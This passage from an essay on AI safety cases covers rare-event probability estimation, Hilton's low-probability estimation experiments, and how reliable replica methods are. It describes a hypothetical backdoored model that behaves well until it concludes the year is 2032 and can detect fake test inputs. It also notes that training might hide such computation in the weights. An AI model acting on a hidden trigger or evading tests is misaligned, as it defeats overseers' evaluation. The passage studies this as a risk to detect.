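ARC's results for wide random networks show that the probabilities of rare events can be calculated, but the evidence for trained networks is less encouraging. Jacob Hilton's *Low probability estimation* (2025) describes experiments on trained language models with one to four layers. The task was to estimate how often a model would favour a particular word or word fragment, when the true probability was between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could use about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model, and the researchers obtained the true rates from a billion runs.

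The best method that used model internals split the model's final internal state into two parts and assumed they were independent. It could then pair the first part from any run with the second part from any other, turning $n$ runs into $n^2$ artificial ones. This beat plain sampling but lost to importance sampling, which favors inputs likely to produce the event and then corrects for that bias. So for these models, the best estimates did not come from an explanation. The set-up is still a good template for testing an explanation, because the events were too rare for the method to observe by sampling but common enough for someone else to measure.

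Inputs also change after deployment, whereas a theorist can fix the distribution of couplings. A safety case can partly deal with this by covering only deployments in which no input becomes more than 1,000 times as common as it was in the analysis. A failure rate of $10^{-9}$ can then rise to at most $10^{-6}$, which is one reason to care about probabilities that seem too small to matter. This bound no longer holds if an attacker can find one bad input and send it repeatedly. When inputs change, an explanation based on the weights has an advantage over test results, because a reviewer can in principle recompute the estimate without waiting for examples of the new inputs.

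Unlike a spin glass, an AI model might behave differently when someone measures it. Hilton imagines a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could give it newspaper articles with false dates, but a capable model might detect from inconsistencies that the articles were fake. Reading the weights could avoid this problem. Suppose three units each detect a different detail, such as the name of the president, and the bad behaviour starts when all three are active. An analyst might find this mechanism without being able to write an article that triggers it.

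Hilton proposes randomising the details that testers cannot guess and estimating how often the trigger would occur among the resulting articles. The shared-cause problem applies here too. If the three units are rarely active in the randomised articles, presuming independence gives a tiny probability that they are all active at once, but in the real 2032 the date would activate them together. An estimator would have to account for the units responding to the same fact, or report the mechanism as well as its probability. If training can conceal a computation as thoroughly as cryptography can, it may be undetectable from the final weights.

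The last objection is that the record may make the replica method look more reliable than it is. People remember the replica calculations that mathematicians later proved, and mathematicians prefer to work on predictions they expect to be true. Suppose physicists made 100 predictions and 60 were right. If half of the right ones became famous theorems, but only a tenth of the wrong ones became famous mistakes, we would remember 30 successes and 4 failures. The method would appear to be right 88 per cent of the time instead of 60.

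Many of the failures are well known, including the replica-symmetric capacity of the binary perceptron and the first thresholds for random 3-SAT, which helps a little. But the successes often came after corrections, as the current value for 3-SAT did. A reviewer of a safety case may see only the first attempt, so the relevant success rate is that of first attempts, which is lower than the rate for results that ended up in textbooks. To estimate it fairly, someone would have to choose a period, collect every replica and cavity prediction from it before looking at the outcomes, and follow up even the forgotten ones. This is more realistic than it was a year ago, because AI systems have recently helped prove several predictions that had been open for decades.
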